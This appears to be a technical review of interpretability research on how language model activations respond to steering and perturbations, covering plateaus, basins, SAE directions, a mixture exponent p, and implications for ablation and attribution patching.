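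The language test used mean activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. A map of the directions between these means showed three basins, the largest of which was English. Individual activations were then rotated along the direction from English to Chinese, with the context removed. The model's most probable next token, recorded at each angle, was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second.

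This suggested an adaptive method that chooses the steering strength separately for each activation. It measures speed along the steering direction and picks the strength, up to a maximum, that moves the activation to the deepest speed minimum outside its own basin. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, the activation is probably already in the Chinese basin, so the method doesn't steer it. If there is no other minimum, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, the method uses a fixed strength.

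Finlayson and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The untuned method adds the difference between the two means without scaling it. The tuned method uses one fixed strength, chosen to work best on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The oracle tries different strengths on each test activation and keeps whichever best suppresses non-Chinese output, so it shows the best any choice of strength could achieve. They tested the methods on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages, which are out of distribution for the tuned strength. The table shows how often the most probable token was Chinese or non-Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

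| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web pages | Chinese, other web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

The headline 19% reduction in non-Chinese output is a relative figure for the other web pages, where the rate fell from 8.18% to 6.61%, or 1.57 percentage points. On Wikipedia it fell by 0.63 points, or about 6% in relative terms. Most of the improvement over the untuned method comes from tuning a single strength. The adaptive method then closes a bit over a third of the remaining gap to the oracle on the other web pages, and less than a tenth on Wikipedia. It does seem to transfer better to new text, as Finlayson and colleagues argue.

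They conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The experiment partly supports this, because the method chooses steering strengths by measuring speed, without checking which language comes out. But the experiment doesn't compare it with an adaptive method that ignores basins. For example, rotating every activation by the same angle would also adjust the strength to each activation's length and might do as well. The test also scores only the next token, for one pair of languages in one model, so it doesn't show whether the steered model writes good Chinese.

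### Sharp responses without basins

An abrupt change in behaviour as steering strength increases isn't enough to show a barrier. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that each unit of steering strength adds a constant amount to a concept's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the concept's probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −5 and rise by 1 per unit. The probability is then 0.7% at strength 0, 12% at 3, 50% at 5, 88% at 7 and 99.3% at 10. These probabilities look like two plateaus with a boundary between them, even though the log-odds rise in a straight line. The paper reports this S-shaped pattern in models steered towards personas.

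Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the same shape from a model that converts each context straight to logits, with no intermediate layers to correct anything. They also steered eleven real language models towards twelve concepts, such as joy and evil, and had another language model judge whether each concept appeared in the output. The curves of concept presence against steering strength were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most probable output and the text degenerated.

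However, the log-odds account doesn't explain the plateaus between prompts. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so on this account it should change linearly. Janiak and colleagues found that it stays nearly flat, jumps, and then flattens again. The other experiments also measure distances and speeds in internal activations, before any conversion to probabilities. Both accounts could still be right, since the interpolation experiments patch early and follow the line between two prompts, while steering usually follows an averaged direction from a middle layer. To show that steering crosses a barrier, a study would need to plot the log-odds or the internal distances as well as the behaviour.

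Taimeskhanov and colleagues also give a reason to adapt the steering strength that doesn't involve basins. In their theory, the probability of most tokens related to the concept rises with strength, peaks, then falls, and the strength at which it peaks depends on the prompt. At very large strengths, the steering vector dominates the residual stream, and after normalisation the output no longer depends on the prompt. A fixed strength would therefore be too small for some prompts and too large for others even if activation space had no barriers. The success of an adaptive method is thus only weak evidence that barriers exist.

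Plateaus may explain why steering often needs such large strengths, since a small push has little effect if it leaves the activation on the same plateau. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream and found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Adding a steering vector after a layer is equivalent to making that layer's contribution larger, so the next layer may cancel part of the steering vector too.

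This kind of correction is probably distinct from whatever produces plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues found that it grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, so it weakens steering at every strength but creates no threshold. It also involves both attention and MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues found it in Gemma but not in GPT-2 or Phi, the opposite of what Janiak and colleagues reported for stable regions in those families.

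The two explanations imply different effects from steering at a later layer. If plateaus are the obstacle, the response should be more gradual, because fewer layers remain to sharpen the boundary. If the next layer's correction is the obstacle, the number of remaining layers should matter much less. Patrawala and colleagues found that correction mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, so it would also weaken late in the model, but this should make the response stronger, not less abrupt.

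## Using perturbations to test for features

If models correct errors in the way Hänni and colleagues proposed, a perturbation along one feature direction should end a plateau sooner than an equally large perturbation spread over many feature directions. Researchers could therefore look for features by finding the directions that end plateaus early. Most candidate features now come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Heimersheim worried that an SAE might learn a direction because a concept is common in the text, whether or not the model uses it. A perturbation test measures the model's response, so it might show which SAE directions the model uses.

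### The sensitive-directions result and its correction

Heimersheim first tried the idea in GPT-2 small in 2024. He had no verified feature direction, so he used the direction from a real activation towards one from an unrelated text. Such a direction should involve only a couple of hundred features, far fewer than a random direction. As predicted, perturbations towards real activations ended the plateau sooner than perturbations towards random vectors with matched mean and covariance.

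Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from a starting activation x to a target t is t − x, so moving along it subtracts x as well as adding t. This weakens features that were already active, which moving along a true feature direction need not do. They instead used the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, and averaged the KL divergence over about two million tokens. These directions had less effect, and the difference between real and random versions nearly disappeared. Heimersheim lost some confidence in the result because of this.

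The early result is doubtful but not clearly wrong, because the correction may not cover all of the original evidence. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in straight lines, whereas Heimersheim had also seen the gap when rotating them. A rotation uses only the part of a direction perpendicular to x, so the −x term drops out. Also, averaging the KL divergence at fixed distances measures the overall effect of a direction, not where each plateau ends.

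The better baseline also helped explain a puzzling result about SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and Wes Gurnee had found that substituting the reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction. He called these errors pathological. But uniformly random directions are a poor baseline here too, because they mostly point where real activations hardly vary. At the sixth layer, the SAE errors had about the same effect as perturbations along t₁ − t₂ directions. At other layers their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, which Lee's longer write-up (2024) does not explain.

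Individual SAE directions all had more effect than uniformly random ones. Whether they also had more effect than the better baseline depended on the SAE. Directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer directions per activation, had larger effects, but Lee notes that they may just lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. Directions from SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, although one might expect them to matter most to the model.

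### Building activations from SAE directions

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tests whether sums of SAE directions behave like real activations. The paper constructs synthetic activations by replacing each SAE direction active in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. A more careful version also preserves the angles between the strongest direction and the others.

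Giglemiani and colleagues first pushed real activations towards various targets and recorded where the late-layer L2 distance rose fastest. The average distance at that point was 20.6 for real targets, 21.7 for the careful synthetic ones, 24.8 for the simple ones and 26.2 for random vectors, so the careful synthetic targets came close to the real ones. However, these directions have the same t − x form that Lee and Heimersheim criticised, and the careful version's advantage over the simple one shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target.

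They then used the synthetic activations as starting points for perturbations. Real activations were the least sensitive to perturbations. The careful synthetic activations were about as sensitive as random vectors, and the simple ones were more sensitive still. An arbitrary sum of SAE directions therefore isn't enough to produce a plateau, even with realistic strengths and angles. This may be because the SAE directions aren't the model's features, or because the sums combine features that never occur together in text, which the construction didn't prevent.

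### Contrastive directions

In 2026, preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B used contrastive directions as candidate features. Each direction came from thirty matched prompts per class, such as the same sentence opening in English and Mandarin. Other directions went from Python to Haskell and from male to female. The researchers rotated activations from held-out prompts towards the opposite class and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

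Contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions. SAE directions mostly had effects similar to random ones, whether they were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or picked at random from the dictionary. The random directions were differences between real activations, which made them a fairly demanding baseline. In Qwen3 1.7B, text generated under the English-to-Mandarin perturbation began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended, and the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at around 80% near 20°.

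These results don't establish that contrastive directions are features and SAE directions are not. The English-to-Mandarin direction subtracts the average English activation, and the experiments applied it to English prompts. Like Heimersheim's original directions, it therefore removes something already present, which a random difference usually doesn't do. A direction could also be sensitive just because later layers give it large weights. A better test would compare a direction with something equally sensitive.

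### Mixtures of two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If the model is especially sensitive to each direction, a mixture should need a larger perturbation to produce the same response, because only part of the mixture lies along either direction.

They rotated the last-token activation at layer 2 and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one, so that both would reach it. The angle so defined marks a point partway up the rise, not the edge of the plateau.

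To form mixtures, they made the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, giving unit vectors d₁ and d₂. A mixture then points along cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second and 45° an equal mixture. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions and θ is that of the mixture, their model is

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

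The two terms are the mixture's components along d₁ and d₂, each divided by the size at which that component alone breaks the plateau. Plotting one term against the other as φ varies gives a superellipse. At p = 2 the curve is a circle, so mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions, after allowing for any difference in sensitivity between d₁ and d₂. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, where the plateau breaks only if one component reaches its own threshold.

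Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that error correction in superposition requires p above 2. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't make every feature direction more sensitive than mixtures of features when there are more features than dimensions.

The measured difference is small. Suppose two directions each break the plateau at 20°. For an equal mixture of the two, the equation becomes sin θ = sin 20° · 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The mixture breaks the plateau at 20° if p = 2 and at about 21° if p = 2.3. Fully independent thresholds would give about 29°.

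They fitted p for each pair of directions in Gemma 2-9B. The contrastive set had 33 directions, covering natural languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender, wealth and tense. From these, they kept the 318 pairs with little overlap. MELBO directions come from a method by Mack and Turner that searches for directions with a large downstream effect. PCA directions are the ones activations vary along most, and each random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations.

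| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.30, so a few extreme pairs don't account for the result. Rotating contrastive directions gradually towards random ones brought p down to about 2. The MELBO evidence is weaker, since its interval nearly reaches 2. MELBO's search also tends to select directions that are more sensitive than their neighbours, which may produce some of the effect.

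The contrastive result held in five more models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It also held when they changed the layers, output measure, threshold or source of the texts, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63. They tested SAE directions only in Gemma, using the 33 that were most active on a sample of web text.

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, they also applied the method to a toy network that removes noise from its input. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096 to 16,384 features, two of which are on at a time. Perturbing along true features gave p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. Contrastive directions might therefore be imperfect estimates of features with a higher p. But the toy network performs error correction by design, so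 the experiment shows that error correction can raise p but doesn't rule out other causes.

### What a raised p can and can't show

SAE directions can look random in the sensitivity test and still have p above 2, because the equation divides out each direction's own plateau-breaking angle. Suppose two SAE directions and two random directions all break the plateau at 40°. An equal mixture of the random pair would also break it at about 40°, but with p = 2.28 an equal mixture of the SAE pair would need about 42°. Only the mixture test would distinguish the SAE directions from the random ones. This could happen if a feature affects later layers only weakly, or if an SAE direction is only roughly aligned with a feature. The two sets of experiments also chose their SAE directions differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

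A p above 2 could also arise without special treatment of either direction. Suppose the later layers were linear, and the changes that d₁ and d₂ cause downstream had a cosine similarity of −0.09. The changes would partly cancel when the directions were mixed, and an equal mixture would break the plateau at the same angle as with p = 2.3. The curve stays within 1% of the superellipse, so the good fits that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report, with typical errors of up to 2%, can't rule this out. For this to explain their results, contrastive pairs would have to cancel more often than they reinforce each other, and the random-difference pairs show no such tendency. Reversing one direction in each pair would be a simple check, since cancellation would become reinforcement, but a genuine p above 2 should stay there.

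Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations. Plateaus may reflect learned robustness unrelated to error correction, perhaps broad basins like those that Finlayson and colleagues found along steering directions. The raised p would then still show that the model treats certain directions preferentially, but it wouldn't be evidence for computation in superposition. Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the model may move slightly perturbed activations back to that surface without using fixed feature directions.

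They also tried to find features by searching for directions with a high p, but in preliminary work they found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. So p is more useful for rejecting candidates than for discovering them, and even rejection depends on their theory of error correction being right.

### Consequences for ablation

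Whatever causes plateaus, the lack of an effect from a small perturbation is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the perturbed direction, since later layers may have removed the change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed injected vectors through a model's later layers and found that their size along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially.

The same problem affects ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution to see whether the output changes. Suppose four components each add 0.25 to a feature's reading, for a total of 1, and a later layer rounds the total to 0 or 1, as Hänni and colleagues proposed. Removing any one leaves 0.75, which the layer rounds back to 1, so each component looks irrelevant. Removing three leaves 0.25, which the layer rounds to 0, and the feature disappears. If real models round in a similar way, researchers need to ablate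 components in groups and try perturbations of several sizes before concluding that something is unused.

Plateau lengths are comparable only between perturbations with the same norm or angle, the same layers and the same threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities under KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. The output measure also affects the shape of the curve. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for perturbations just before the conversion to logits, when no layers remain to correct them.

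### Consequences for gradient-based attribution

Activation patching requires a separate run for every component, so researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to an activation by the proposed change to that activation. This assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. On a plateau that rate is close to zero, so the estimate can be too small when the proposed change would cross a boundary.

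*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of this problem, known as saturation. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 1 to 0 changes the output by 0.993. The gradient at x = 1 is 0.034, so a linear estimate misses nearly all of the effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in attention, where the softmax levels off. They corrected it by recomputing the attention weights exactly.

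Most of the error in attribution patching seems to arise downstream of the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th in importance by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching on the residual stream more accurate, so other nonlinearities must be responsible. Plateaus also survive the removal of LayerNorm, which is consistent with a link between plateaus and these errors, but neither study measured plateaus, so the link is an inference.

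Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it did so by about a factor of two on average. In the case they plotted, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas on a plateau it would barely change at first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found underestimates in a robot-control model, but they grew worse in later layers. Plateaus probably don't explain that result, because they should cause smaller errors in later layers, where fewer layers remain to sharpen the response.

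Zhang and Wang's remedy adds a correction based on the second derivative. On a flat plateau the second derivative may also be close to zero, so a correction computed at the starting point could still miss the boundary. Dividing the path into steps and recomputing the derivatives at each step should work better. In GPT-2, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the error for the most important components fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with a single correction and to 3.0% with five steps. In Pythia-410M, where the perturbations were unusually large, a single correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

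### Consequences for evaluating SAEs

SAE research needs a test of whether directions matter to the model, because the usual measures are poor at showing this. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activations they had constrained to random values (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while the trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

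Sensitivity alone doesn't fill this gap, because whether a model seems unusually sensitive to an SAE direction depends on the baseline. The exponent p is more promising because it separated SAE directions from three kinds of control, although in only one model and one SAE. Measuring p for the random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test. If their directions also had p above 2, the result in Gemma would be weak evidence that training had found the model's features.
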